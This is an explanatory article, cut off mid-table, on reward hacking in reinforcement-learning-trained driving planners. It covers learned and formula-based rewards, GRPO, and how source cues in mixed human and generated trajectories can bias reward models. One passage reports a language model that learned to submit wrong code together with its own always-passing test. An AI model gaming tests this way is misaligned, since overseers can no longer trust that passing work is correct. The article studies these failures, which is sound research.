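# Reward hacking in driving planners when generated and human trajectories differ

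## How a driving planner is trained with a learned reward

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. Developers usually train it first to copy recorded human driving. Many then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the planner proposes several paths for a scene, a reward function scores each path, and training makes the high-scoring paths more likely. The reward function can be a fixed formula or a neural network trained on people's judgements of which of two paths is better driving. Both kinds contain errors, and training can lead to reward hacking, where the planner learns to exploit those errors and its score rises but its driving does not improve.

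### What a planner outputs, and what imitation teaches it

A modern planner takes in camera images (sometimes laser scans too), the car's speed and acceleration, and a coarse navigation command such as left, straight or right. It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of future positions, often with headings, at fixed time steps. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses eight points spread over four seconds. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) uses five seconds at four points per second. A separate controller turns the points into steering and acceleration. The car drives only the first fraction of the plan before the planner runs again on fresh sensor data.

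A generative planner can produce many different trajectories for the same scene, and diffusion models are a common way to build one. During training, the developer takes a trajectory $\tau_0$ that a human driver actually drove in scene $x$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen level $k$, and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to recover the noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,\; k,\; x\right) \right\|^2$$

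Here $\bar\alpha_k$ sets how much of the original trajectory remains at level $k$. To plan, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps (ten in the planner of Li and colleagues), and different starting noise leads to different trajectories. Flow-matching planners also start from noise, but they learn a velocity field that transforms it into a trajectory. Token-by-token planners generate the trajectory as a sequence of symbols, the way a language model generates text.

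The imitation loss measures how closely a plan resembles what one driver did on one occasion, not whether it is safe or comfortable, and a scene often allows several good plans. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew up to 128 trajectories per scene from each of four imitation-trained planners and kept the best one according to a ten-point score built on human ratings. Even so, all four planners scored below the 8.13 that the recorded human trajectories earned. The samples had clustered around the recorded manoeuvre, so they included few of the better alternatives. Reinforcement learning is added after imitation mainly because a reward can rank trajectories that nobody drove.

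### From preference pairs to a reward model

To train a reward model, developers first collect several candidate trajectories for the same scene. They then ask someone to compare the trajectories, because even people find it hard to give a scene an absolute score, as Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gen-Drive*. Each comparison yields a preference pair, a winner and a loser from the same starting situation.

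An early example comes from traffic simulation, where a model generates the motion of all the vehicles in a scene. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, took 500 recorded scenes, generated five possible futures for each, and asked labellers to pick the most realistic. The chosen future beat the other four, which gave four pairs per scene. When labellers answered that none of the five looked realistic, the researchers paired the recorded future with the generated ones and made the recording the winner.

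The reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that takes a scene and a trajectory and returns a single number. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,A) - r_\phi(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label people actually chose, with $\tau_w$ the winner and $\tau_l$ the loser:

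$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,\tau_w) - r_\phi(x,\tau_l)\big)$$

If the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, the modeled probability of the human choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 if the winner's reward is 2 lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so the absolute level of the reward in a scene is arbitrary. Any feature that tends to separate winners from losers can be used to lower the loss, even one unrelated to driving.

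### Sampling a group and shifting the planner

Once the developer has a learned reward, they use it to update the planner, most often with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *OR Else* (2026) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning in language models. *RAF-VLA* (2026) describes GRPO as the standard training strategy for recent driving models that combine vision, language and action.

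For each scene the planner samples a group of $K$ trajectories. Li and colleagues use eight and Lu and colleagues sixteen. The reward function scores each one, and the rule converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a car is coming up behind a cyclist and the planner samples four trajectories, with these invented rewards:

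| Trajectory | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down and follow | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: pass with a wide gap | 3 | +1 | +1.41 |
| C: pass with a narrow gap | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| D: slow down later, then follow | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The update makes trajectories like B more likely and trajectories like C less likely, while A and D have no effect. In the usual version, each advantage multiplies the ratio between the trajectory's new probability and its old one. Clipping that ratio (at 0.8 and 1.2 in the work of Lu and colleagues) removes the incentive to change the probability further in one update. A diffusion planner doesn't choose a trajectory in a single step, so Li and colleagues treat every denoising step as a decision and give the reward after the last one. Most developers also add a penalty that keeps the planner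 close to its imitation-trained starting point.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the scale of the differences between rewards, so rewards of 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00 would produce essentially the same advantages as those in the table. When the sampled trajectories are nearly alike in quality, small quirks of the reward function therefore determine the direction of the planner's update. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary samples from an imitation-trained planner do fall into one manoeuvre with almost identical scores. We infer from the arithmetic that quirks then dominate the update, since their experiments did not isolate the effect.

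### Rewards that follow a formula

GRPO works with any source of scores, and many driving developers use a rule-based one. The best known comes from the benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced in *NAVSIM*. The planner sees one moment of a recorded scene and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulated controller and a simple vehicle model follow that trajectory at ten steps per second while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. Rules then compute the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

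$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC, no collisions, falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC, drivable area compliance, falls to 0 if the car leaves the road surface. EP is the car's progress along the route divided by an estimate of how far it could safely get. TTC, time to collision, falls to 0 if, at any point, holding its speed and heading would soon make the car hit something. C is comfort, which depends on acceleration and jerk. A trajectory that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise faultless scores 11/12, or 0.92, and one that causes a collision with another car scores 0. *FocusDrive* (2026), like many other projects, uses this score directly as the GRPO reward.

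The rules require a map and the positions of all relevant objects, so they only work on scenes with those annotations. Xu and colleagues add that PDMS works poorly in unusual situations. They note that a flock of birds is hard to represent as an object with a predicted path, and that a driver may be right to put two wheels off the road in an emergency.

WOD-E2E introduces a dataset and a second kind of formula. The dataset contains 4,021 twenty-second driving segments of rare situations, which together make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For a critical moment in a segment, an existing motion model, not a human driver, generates up to 64 candidate trajectories. Software thins them to a small varied set, usually fewer than twelve, and human raters choose three. The raters start each trajectory at 10 points and deduct 2 for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless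 braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when faults combine. At least one of the three trajectories must count as safe and feasible.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) measures how close a planner's trajectory comes to these three. At 3 seconds, each rated trajectory carries a box around its position that allows an error of 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways. At 5 seconds the allowances are 7.2 m and 1.8 m. All of them shrink with the starting speed, down to half size when the car is nearly stationary. A plan inside the box receives the full rating $s$. Outside it, the score decays as

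$$s \times 0.1^{\,m-1}$$

where $m$ is the larger of the two errors after dividing each by its allowance. The calculation takes the best score among the three rated trajectories at each of the two times, averages the two results, and raises anything below 4 to 4. Take a fast-moving car and a path with a rating of 9, the other two rated paths being far away. A plan that is 6 m too far ahead at 3 seconds has $m = 1.5$ and scores 2.8 there. If it is back inside the box at 5 seconds it scores 9, and its RFS is 5.9.

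RFS is a formula based on human ratings, so it can be computed only for scenes that raters have scored. It can help as a GRPO reward, and Lu and colleagues raised the score on held-out scenes from about 7.7 to 8.2. They also saw two ways a planner could exploit it. The formula checks only two moments, so the trajectory can deviate between them without penalty. It also takes the maximum over the rated paths, so a planner can overfit to whichever high-rated path is easiest to match. The team trained on a modified version that checks every second and blends the three ratings.

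A learned reward model removes the need for ratings or annotated road users in each new scene. The model in *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, judges a trajectory from the front camera image and a short text input. But a learned reward is less transparent than a formula. Anyone can see from the RFS formula that it ignores the fourth second, whereas the gaps in a learned reward are hidden in a network's weights.

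### When the score and the driving part ways

PDMS and RFS are both open-loop scores, meaning the planner produces one plan and is never shown the results of following it. In closed-loop evaluation, the car executes the plan and the planner plans again from wherever the car ends up, so small errors can build on each other. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners and found that ranking them by PDMS gave a similar order to ranking them by closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of 0.90). One exception was SafeDrive, a cautious planner that came third on PDMS but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly is penalized. The sample is small, and a correlation across finished planners is weak evidence about what happens when one planner is trained directly to raise its score.

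Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, recorded 13.2 km of downtown driving and set some street blocks aside for testing. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a PDMS-type reward, to a diffusion planner that had already learned by imitation from the training blocks. Its open-loop score rose from 0.784 to 0.809. The closed-loop test used 90 short events from the test blocks, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed them. In this test, the planner's success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and its rate of at-fault collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%.

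The researchers traced the problem to the opening of each plan, which was about 0.7 m/s faster than the car's current speed. This error had almost no effect on the reward. Speeding up the opening of recorded human trajectories by 1 m/s changed their score by less than 0.001 on average. But the opening is the only part of each plan that the car executes before replanning. Most of the speed error (0.64 m/s) was already present after imitation, so it explains why the reward failed to fix the problem better than it explains the additional collisions. When the researchers repeated the training on NAVSIM data, open-loop score and closed-loop success both rose slightly, so the reversal does not always occur.

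This is what reward hacking means here. A planner gains reward through errors in the reward, while the quality its developers wanted does not improve. It involves no intent. Reward hacking also occurs outside driving. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks learned to give a wrong solution along with its own test that always passes. It did this in 49.8% of its answers under one prompt.

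### The problem of two sources

A learned reward model can lead to this failure when its training pairs mix trajectories that people drove with trajectories that a generative planner produced. The two differ in ways that have nothing to do with good driving, referred to here as source cues. If the human trajectory wins most of the mixed pairs, rewarding a source cue lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so the network may learn to recognise where a trajectory came from instead of how good the driving is. During reinforcement learning, every trajectory in the group comes from the planner, so the cue gives a higher reward to whichever sample happens to look most like a recording. In the cyclist example, suppose that trajectory C, the narrow pass, carries a faint pattern typical of recorded positions, for which the reward model adds 2 points. The rewards become 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the advantages −1,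 +1, +1 and −1. The update now strengthens the narrow pass as much as the wide one and weakens both of the trajectories that stay behind the cyclist. This chain of steps follows from the formulas, but few experiments have tested it from end to end in driving. How often it happens in practice depends on how large the cues are, how readily a reward model learns them, and how far the planner can move towards them.

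## How generated trajectories differ from human ones

Generated trajectories differ from human ones in the noise on individual waypoints, in whether a car could follow them, in data format and in the range of driving they cover. Some of these differences are driving faults, which a reward should penalize, while others only reveal whether a trajectory is generated or human. The human trajectories also vary in origin, since people drove some and only rated others. Researchers have measured the gaps in separate papers, with different planners and datasets, so the results are better evidence that the gaps exist than of which is largest.

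### Noise on individual waypoints

The noise that a diffusion planner learns to remove is independent at every waypoint, and some error usually remains. Planners that predict each waypoint directly also make small, partly separate errors. An error of 5 cm is invisible on a map, but it grows when anyone computes acceleration, which for positions $x_i$ at time step $\Delta t$ is

$$a_i = \frac{x_{i+1} - 2x_i + x_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

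If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared weights sum to $1 + 4 + 1 = 6$, and the acceleration error is $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$. With $\sigma$ = 5 cm, the error is 0.49 m/s² at steps of 0.5 s, about the same as the deceleration from a light touch of the brakes. At steps of 0.1 s, it is 12.2 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can brake on a dry road.

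Some planners predict the displacement from each waypoint to the next, as Li and colleagues do in their work on human feedback. Acceleration is then the difference between two neighbouring displacements, so only two errors enter and the result is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$, or 0.28 m/s² at 0.5 s steps. The price is that the planner must add up displacements to get positions, and the errors add up with them. The same arithmetic gives the other quantities, again for independent errors of 5 cm:

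| Error in | Positions, 0.5 s steps | Positions, 0.1 s steps | Displacements, 0.5 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 | 12.2 | 0.28 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.8 | 224 | 0.98 |
| Position after 4 s (m) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

These values are calculated by assuming that position errors along the path are independent. If a planner instead places the whole path 5 cm too far left, the errors cancel and the acceleration is correct. Real errors probably fall between these two cases. Both output formats are in use, and *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares them within a single planner, so generated trajectories do not all have the same noise pattern. A reward model trained to detect jitter in one planner's output may detect less of it in another's.

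*A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published description of the problem in driving. Its planner chooses from a pool that combines a vocabulary of trajectories clustered from recorded driving with versions of those trajectories that a diffusion model has adapted to the scene. The vocabulary trajectories are typically smooth. The diffusion versions can zig-zag and develop kinks far from the car, because independent noise of equal size suits neither the short steps at the start nor the long-range end. If the scoring module switches between the two kinds from one frame to the next, the plan becomes unstable and the ride less comfortable. To fix this, the paper's method smooths the noise over time before adding it, and makes it smaller near the car and larger far away. Wu and colleagues were concerned with comfort,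 not with a scorer that recognises a trajectory's source, but that could happen when one network scores both kinds.

Reinforcement learning can make the noise worse. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) samples deterministically when the planner drives, but adds random noise at each denoising step during reinforcement learning so that the planner explores. Independent noise on each waypoint makes the path jagged. The trajectories that a reward model scores in training can therefore be rougher than the ones the car would execute.

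*DiffusionDriveV2* avoids the jaggedness by drawing only two random factors per trajectory, one that stretches it lengthwise and one that stretches it sideways. With a lengthwise factor of 1.05, a steady 10 m/s plan stays smooth but runs at 10.5 m/s from the first step, while the car is still doing 10 m/s. Zhu and colleagues found a more severe version of this opening-speed error in another planner. The error could also be a cue to the trajectory's source.

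Fitting a smooth curve through the predicted points doesn't necessarily help. In robot navigation, *SanD-Planner* (2026) compares separate waypoints with two kinds of spline, each defined by eight predicted points. The waypoints gave rough paths that were harder to track. Cubic splines, which pass through every point, spread the prediction noise along the whole curve. B-splines, which only need to pass near the points, performed best. The waypoint paths also extended only 1.4 m ahead, against about 6 m for the splines, so noise doesn't fully explain their worse navigation results.

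### Paths a car cannot follow

A trajectory can be smooth and still turn more tightly than the car is able to. The most detailed measurements are those of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive*, who tested diffusion planners on NAVSIM. They computed the curvature $\kappa$ of each planned path (one divided by the turning radius) and compared it with a limit that depends on speed $v$:

$$\kappa_{\max} = \min\left(0.166,\; \frac{6}{v^2}\right)$$

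The first term, in units of 1/m, comes from the 6 m turning radius of the Chrysler Pacifica used to record the data. The second caps sideways acceleration at 6 m/s², which the researchers describe as near the limit of handling. It becomes the stricter limit above about 6 m/s, and at 15 m/s it rules out turns with a radius below 38 m.

The team reproduced two existing diffusion planners and counted the scenes in which the planned trajectory broke the turning limit. DiffusionDrive, which starts from noised vocabulary trajectories, broke it in 8.59% of scenes. ReCogDrive, which attaches a diffusion planner to a vision-language model, broke it in 8.05%. There is no matching figure for recorded human trajectories. A real car cannot turn more tightly than its turning circle allows, though measurement noise could make it appear to in a recording of slow driving.

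The researchers then changed their own planner one step at a time, before any reinforcement learning:

| Version | PDMS | Scenes over the limit | Cases below 2 m/s | Cases at 2 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicts the noise | 85.32 | 11.36% | 826 | 554 |
| Network predicts the clean trajectory | 86.56 | 7.51% | 677 | 235 |
| Same, with a curvature penalty in training | 86.57 | 0.13% | 8 | 8 |

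The first change removed 58% of the violations at higher speed but only 18% of those below 2 m/s. Wang and colleagues suggest that the low-speed violations come more from local irregularities and waypoint spacing. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If each waypoint has an independent sideways error of $\sigma$, the curvature error is roughly $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/(v\Delta t)^2$, where $v$ is the speed and $\Delta t$ is the time between waypoints. With a 5 cm error and 0.5 s steps, this is a negligible 0.005 per metre at 10 m/s, but 0.49 per metre at 1 m/s, three times the car's maximum curvature. The team smoothed each path lightly before measuring it, so the true effect is smaller, but it would still add violations mainly at low speed.

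The change from the second row to the third matters most for reward models. Violations fell by a factor of almost sixty, while PDMS rose by 0.01 points. So a feature that might separate generated from recorded trajectories can vary widely while this measure of driving quality barely changes.

Reinforcement learning widened the gap between generated and human trajectories. ReCogDrive's violation rate rose from 8.05% to 15.5% after GRPO. In *FeaXDrive*'s own planner, which by then also steered its samples back onto the road during denoising, GRPO on the benchmark score alone raised PDMS from 88.75 to 90.56 and violations from 0.88% to 5.79%. Adding a curvature term to the reward gave a PDMS of 90.00 and a violation rate of 2.40%. These experiments used a formula as the reward, so they don't directly test a learned reward. But they show that the statistics of generated trajectories can change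 during training. A reward model fitted to samples from the original planner will then have to score trajectories unlike the ones it learned from.

A generated trajectory's heading can also disagree with its direction of travel. Angles wrap around, so 179° and −179° are nearly the same direction but numerically far apart, and adding noise to them can cause jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore add noise only to the positions and predict the heading with a separate output of the network. Heading and direction of travel agree in a recording because a real car produced both, but with separate outputs they agree only as well as the network has learned to make them. The size of the mismatch in practice remains to be measured, but a network could detect it without any information about the scene.

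### Differences in format

Two trajectories that describe identical driving can still differ in data format. Planners for the nuScenes dataset and the Bench2Drive simulator benchmark usually output six points over three seconds, while the format is eight points over four seconds in NAVSIM and twenty over five seconds in WOD-E2E. A developer who combines sources has to convert at least one of them, which introduces artifacts. Suppose a plan has a point every 0.5 s for a car accelerating steadily at 1 m/s², and the developer interpolates linearly to get a point every 0.1 s. The speed is then constant within each half-second and jumps by 0.5 m/s at its end, so the computed acceleration is zero at four points out of five and 5 m/s² at the fifth. No human driver produces this pattern, and a network can easily detect it.

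Rounding has a similar effect. Several entries on the WOD-E2E leaderboard are language models that write waypoints as text with a limited number of digits. Rounding to 10 cm causes a typical position error of 2.9 cm, which produces an acceleration error of about 1.1 m/s² at WOD-E2E's quarter-second steps. Rounding to 1 cm cuts both errors to a tenth, but every coordinate is still a whole number of centimetres, unlike in raw recordings.

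Trajectories can also differ because they track different points on the vehicle. Xu and colleagues give positions for the vehicle's centre, whereas other software may follow the rear axle. If the two points are 1.5 m apart, a 30° turn shifts one version of the same drive 0.75 m sideways relative to the other. The versions are identical on a straight road, so a check on straight driving would not reveal the mismatch.

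A car's localisation software usually combines several sensors and filters the result, so a logged trajectory is already smoother than the raw measurements. To produce vocabulary trajectories, the clustering method that Wu and colleagues use also averages the recordings in each cluster, and averaging 100 of them cuts independent noise to a tenth. The result is an average of human trajectories that nobody drove exactly, and it may be smoother than any real drive.

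### What each source covers

Recorded human driving contains very few failures. *DiffRefiner* (2025) reports that the human driver on NAVSIM scores 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort. The human scores only 87.5 for progress, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the human's PDMS of 94.8 and a perfect score.

Planners' raw samples break driving rules more often than the trajectories they finally select. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, checked every proposal of two planners on NAVSIM's training scenes. Among DiffusionDrive's proposals, 16.6% failed the collision rule and 15.8% failed the drivable-area rule. For MeanFuser, which generates its candidates in a single step, 8.4% and 8.9% failed. DiffusionDrive's leaderboard scores on the two rules, 98.2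 and 96.2, imply much lower failure rates, mainly because a leaderboard judges only the trajectory that the planner finally selects. A reward model used with GRPO, however, has to score the raw samples.

Collisions and road departures are real faults, and in mixed data they are also near-perfect signs that a trajectory was generated. But at least two-thirds of DiffusionDrive's proposals have neither fault, even if no proposal has both. When one of these is paired with a human trajectory, the reward model has to predict the label from some other difference, which might be a genuine difference in judgement, such as a larger gap to a cyclist, or just jitter.

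Generated trajectories also bunch together, as Lu and colleagues found. *DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to each training scene having only one recorded trajectory, so the loss is lowest when the planner puts all its probability on that one. Taken literally, this argument is too strong because it treats every scene in isolation. A network also learns from thousands of similar scenes in which drivers chose differently, so its trajectories keep some variety.

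Song and colleagues measured how much a planner's trajectories for the same scene differ from one another. They took six trajectories per scene, averaged the distance between every pair at a given moment, and divided by the average distance from the starting point. On nuScenes, averaged over one, two and three seconds, this spread was 0.11 for MomAD, 0.13 for SparseDrive and 0.15 for DiffusionDrive. Their own planner reached 0.21 after reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity. Its collision rate was 0.07%, against 0.08% for SparseDrive, so a wide spread is not necessarily a fault.

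*DiffusionDriveV2* applies nearly the same measure to twenty raw samples per scene on NAVSIM, here as a percentage, together with the PDMS of the top-ranked samples:

| Planner | Spread | PDMS, top 1 | PDMS, top 5 | PDMS, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2, after GRPO | 30.3 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 |

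The plain diffusion planner produced nearly the same trajectory twenty times. DiffusionDrive avoids this by starting each sample from a different vocabulary trajectory, which makes the samples more varied but leaves many of them poor. DiffusionDrive's 42.3 here is consistent with its 0.15 on nuScenes, since the datasets and the number of samples differ. GRPO made the samples better but less varied. Li and colleagues also saw variety fall with a different reward, and their diversity score dropped from 0.36 to 0.26 on scenes that called for assertive driving.

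A reward model that scores trajectories one at a time cannot measure their spread directly, but it can detect whether a trajectory is typical. If most generated samples follow the lane at average speed, an unusual but sound manoeuvre is more likely to come from a person, so being unusual is weak evidence that a trajectory is human. If the planner's samples are widely spread and poor, as DiffusionDrive's are, being unusual could instead suggest that a trajectory was generated.

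### Driven and annotated trajectories

The term "human trajectory" covers several kinds of data, and both kinds in WOD-E2E come partly from software. The recorded trajectories include both manual driving and driving by Waymo's software. A motion model generated the rated trajectories, and people only chose and scored them.

The rated trajectories cover more bad driving than recordings do. The best of the three in each scene never scores below 6 out of 10, but the second and especially the third often do. Xu and colleagues create this range deliberately. Software sorts the candidates by speed, acceleration and lane changes and typically takes the leftmost, middle and rightmost of a group, and raters must then include alternatives that may be worse. Since all three come from the same kind of model, a preference pair built from two of them contains little information about source. If a developer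 instead pairs a rated trajectory with the recording, or with a sample from the planner being trained, the two trajectories come from different sources.

Raters also know more than the driver did, because they can play the scene forward and see how each candidate trajectory would interact with what other road users actually did. Slowing down for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb is a reasonable choice that looks overcautious in hindsight. Processing the coordinates cannot remove this difference, because it lies in what people prefer rather than in waypoint statistics.

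Human driving data can be selective too. Li and colleagues identified scenes that reveal driving style by looking for moments when a human driver took over from the automated system. Right after a takeover, the driver starts from a situation the software created and may make sharper corrections than in ordinary driving. A reward model trained on such data could associate abrupt corrections with human driving, and therefore with good driving.

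### Which differences a reward should punish

Some differences between generated and human trajectories disappear once a controller turns the plan into motion, so it is useful to check which ones remain. NAVSIM's rules measure only those that remain, because they score the simulated car's path rather than the waypoints. When Li, Zhang and colleagues designed slightly faulty trajectories, they had to avoid sideways excursions of about 7 cm because the controller erased them. It should also remove much of a 5 cm jitter. This helps explain why DiffusionDrive, and ReCogDrive after GRPO, both score 100 for comfort despite their curvature violations. A learned reward model that takes raw waypoints as input still receives the differences the controller would have removed.

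The verdicts below follow from that test and are judgements, not measurements:

| Difference | Driving fault? |
|---|---|
| Jitter of a few centimetres | Only if the car's controller passes it on to the passengers |
| Too much curvature at speed | Yes: the car will leave the planned path or corner near its limit |
| Curvature spikes when almost stationary | Mostly not, unless the car really has to make a tight turn |
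| Heading that disagrees with the path | Only if the controller uses the heading |
| Time step, rounding, reference point, smoothing of logs | No |
| Collision or leaving the road | Yes, apart from rare emergencies |
| Common or unusual manoeuvre | Not in itself |
| Rated instead of driven | No |

Format differences are easy to handle because a developer can remove them from both generated and human trajectories without losing information about the driving. Collisions and excessive curvature at speed must remain in the trajectories that the reward model scores, because if a developer smooths an impossible turn into a possible one before scoring, the planner is rewarded for a path it did not propose. Jitter is harder to handle because the filter that removes it also softens a real emergency swerve. How much filtering is safe depends on the controller that will follow the plan.

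## How preference pairs teach a reward model to recognise the source

A reward model learns a source cue only if the cue helps it predict which trajectory wins, and that depends on how the developer builds the preference pairs. Some developers pair a human trajectory with a generated one, and others take both trajectories from the same source. A short calculation shows why this choice matters, and a few experiments support the result.

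### Why mixed pairs favour a source cue

Suppose a reward has only two terms:

$$r = a\,q + b\,s$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the driving, $s$ is 1 for a human trajectory and 0 for a generated one, and training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. If $\Delta q$ is the human trajectory's quality minus the generated trajectory's quality, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(\text{human wins}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b)$$

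When both trajectories come from the same source, $b$ cancels, so only mixed pairs can teach the model a value for it.

Now suppose that human trajectories win a share $p$ of the mixed pairs regardless of quality. Then $\Delta q$ predicts nothing, the best $a$ is zero, and the average loss and its slope are

$$L(b) = -p\ln\sigma(b) - (1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(b)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{db} = \sigma(b) - p$$

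The loss is lowest where $\sigma(b) = p$, which means

$$b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If human trajectories win half the pairs, $b$ is 0. If they win 80%, $b$ is 1.39, and if they win 99%, it is 4.60. If they always win, the loss keeps falling as $b$ increases, so $b$ grows without limit. It grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, and in practice early stopping or a penalty on large weights stops the growth.

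A reward model can learn to favour human trajectories even when every label is correct. Suppose the human trajectory is better in 80% of the mixed pairs and labellers always pick the better one. A network that measured quality exactly could predict every label from $q$ and would not need $b$. But if the quality difference depends entirely on something missing from the network's input, such as a cyclist's speed, the best fit is $b = 1.39$. Real networks fall between these cases. Adding same-source pairs improves the estimate of $a$, but it reduces $b$ only to the extent that the better estimate of quality explains why human trajectories win.

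A large $b$ also makes it harder for the reward model to learn about driving quality. When the human trajectory is preferred, the effect of a mixed pair on $a$ is proportional to $1-\sigma(a\,\Delta q + b)$. For trajectories of similar quality, this factor falls from about 0.5 at $b = 0$ to about 0.007 at $b = 5$, so the pair barely changes $a$.

The network does not actually receive $s$ as an input and has to infer it from cues such as jitter or rounding. During GRPO, a perfect detector would do no harm, because it would add the same bonus to every sample's reward, and subtracting the mean would remove it. The bonus affects the planner only because a real network's estimate of $s$ varies between samples.

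### Pairs from a single source

*Gen-Drive*, by Huang and colleagues, uses no mixed pairs. Its diffusion model generates the motion of the car and its surroundings together. For each of 5,000 scenes, the researchers steered the model towards 32 goals and formed 50 pairs from the results. They had found the goals by clustering recorded driving. Software first checked how much the two plans in a pair differed and whether either led to a collision or left the road. If these checks did not decide a pair, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compared the plans using a camera image, two overhead views and the coordinates. The paper does not report how many pairs GPT-4o decided.

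The team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on these pairs and tested it in closed loop on the nuPlan benchmark, where other road users repeat their recorded motion:

| Planner | Score with one sample | Score with the best of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.851 (0.809 if PDM score selects) |
| Fine-tuned on the learned reward | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| Fine-tuned on the PDM score | 0.855 | not reported |

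The learned reward did better than the rule-based PDM score both for selecting samples and for training, although a fully rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, still scored highest at 0.912. The fine-tuned planner scored 0.875 after 1,000 steps and 0.846 after 1,500. After 2,000 steps it scored 0.812, lower than without any fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planner had begun to exploit the reward. A learned bonus for human trajectories is an unlikely cause, since no human trajectory won a pair in the reward model's training data. Single-source pairs therefore remove that bonus but leave other errors in the reward.

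The labels may also reflect superficial cues. GPT-4o's explanation for one choice cites the greater spread and curvature of the waypoints as evidence of responsive driving. Curvature could be a sign of responsive driving, but it can also be noise, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to reward curvature.

Source cues can remain even when one generator produces both members of a pair. In language models, *Icon²* (2025) warns that different prompts or sampling settings can leave superficial traces in the responses, so developers usually generate each pair with the same settings. The equivalent mistake in driving would be to take the winners from a low-noise sampler and the losers from a high-noise one. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this by using an offline evaluator to score one planner's candidates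 and then grouping them by score. It uses only the quarter of the candidates closest to the human trajectory, so its preferences cover little unusual driving.

Pairs of two human-driven trajectories would also cancel $b$, but they are scarce because driving logs record only one trajectory per scene, as Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*. The rated trajectories in WOD-E2E do not provide such pairs, because a motion model generated them. Li and colleagues labelled recorded clips of human driving by style and rewarded the planner for staying close to the recorded trajectory, without a learned reward model. They used pairs only for evaluation, in which five annotators compared trajectories from two planners without knowing which planner had produced each one.

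Even with enough pairs of human trajectories, a reward model trained only on those pairs would have no generated trajectories in its training data. It would have to extrapolate to score a planner's samples, which contain jitter and occasional impossible turns.

### DriveCritic's pairs as an example

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) built 5,730 mixed pairs from NAVSIM scenes to train and test a model that judges driving. Each pair contains the recorded human trajectory and one from a fixed trajectory vocabulary. No planner generated the alternatives, but the calculation above applies to any two sources that a network can tell apart.

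The researchers were looking for scenes where an extended version of PDMS (EPDMS) misjudges human driving. In the lane-against-progress pairs, one trajectory stays in its lane, while the other strays more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over two seconds but makes clearly more progress. In the progress-only pairs, both trajectories get full marks for everything except progress, and the human is always the slower one. One of the researchers labelled the test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous:

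| Test pairs | Human trajectory chosen | Share | Fitted $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane against progress | 608 of 663 | 91.7% | 2.40 |
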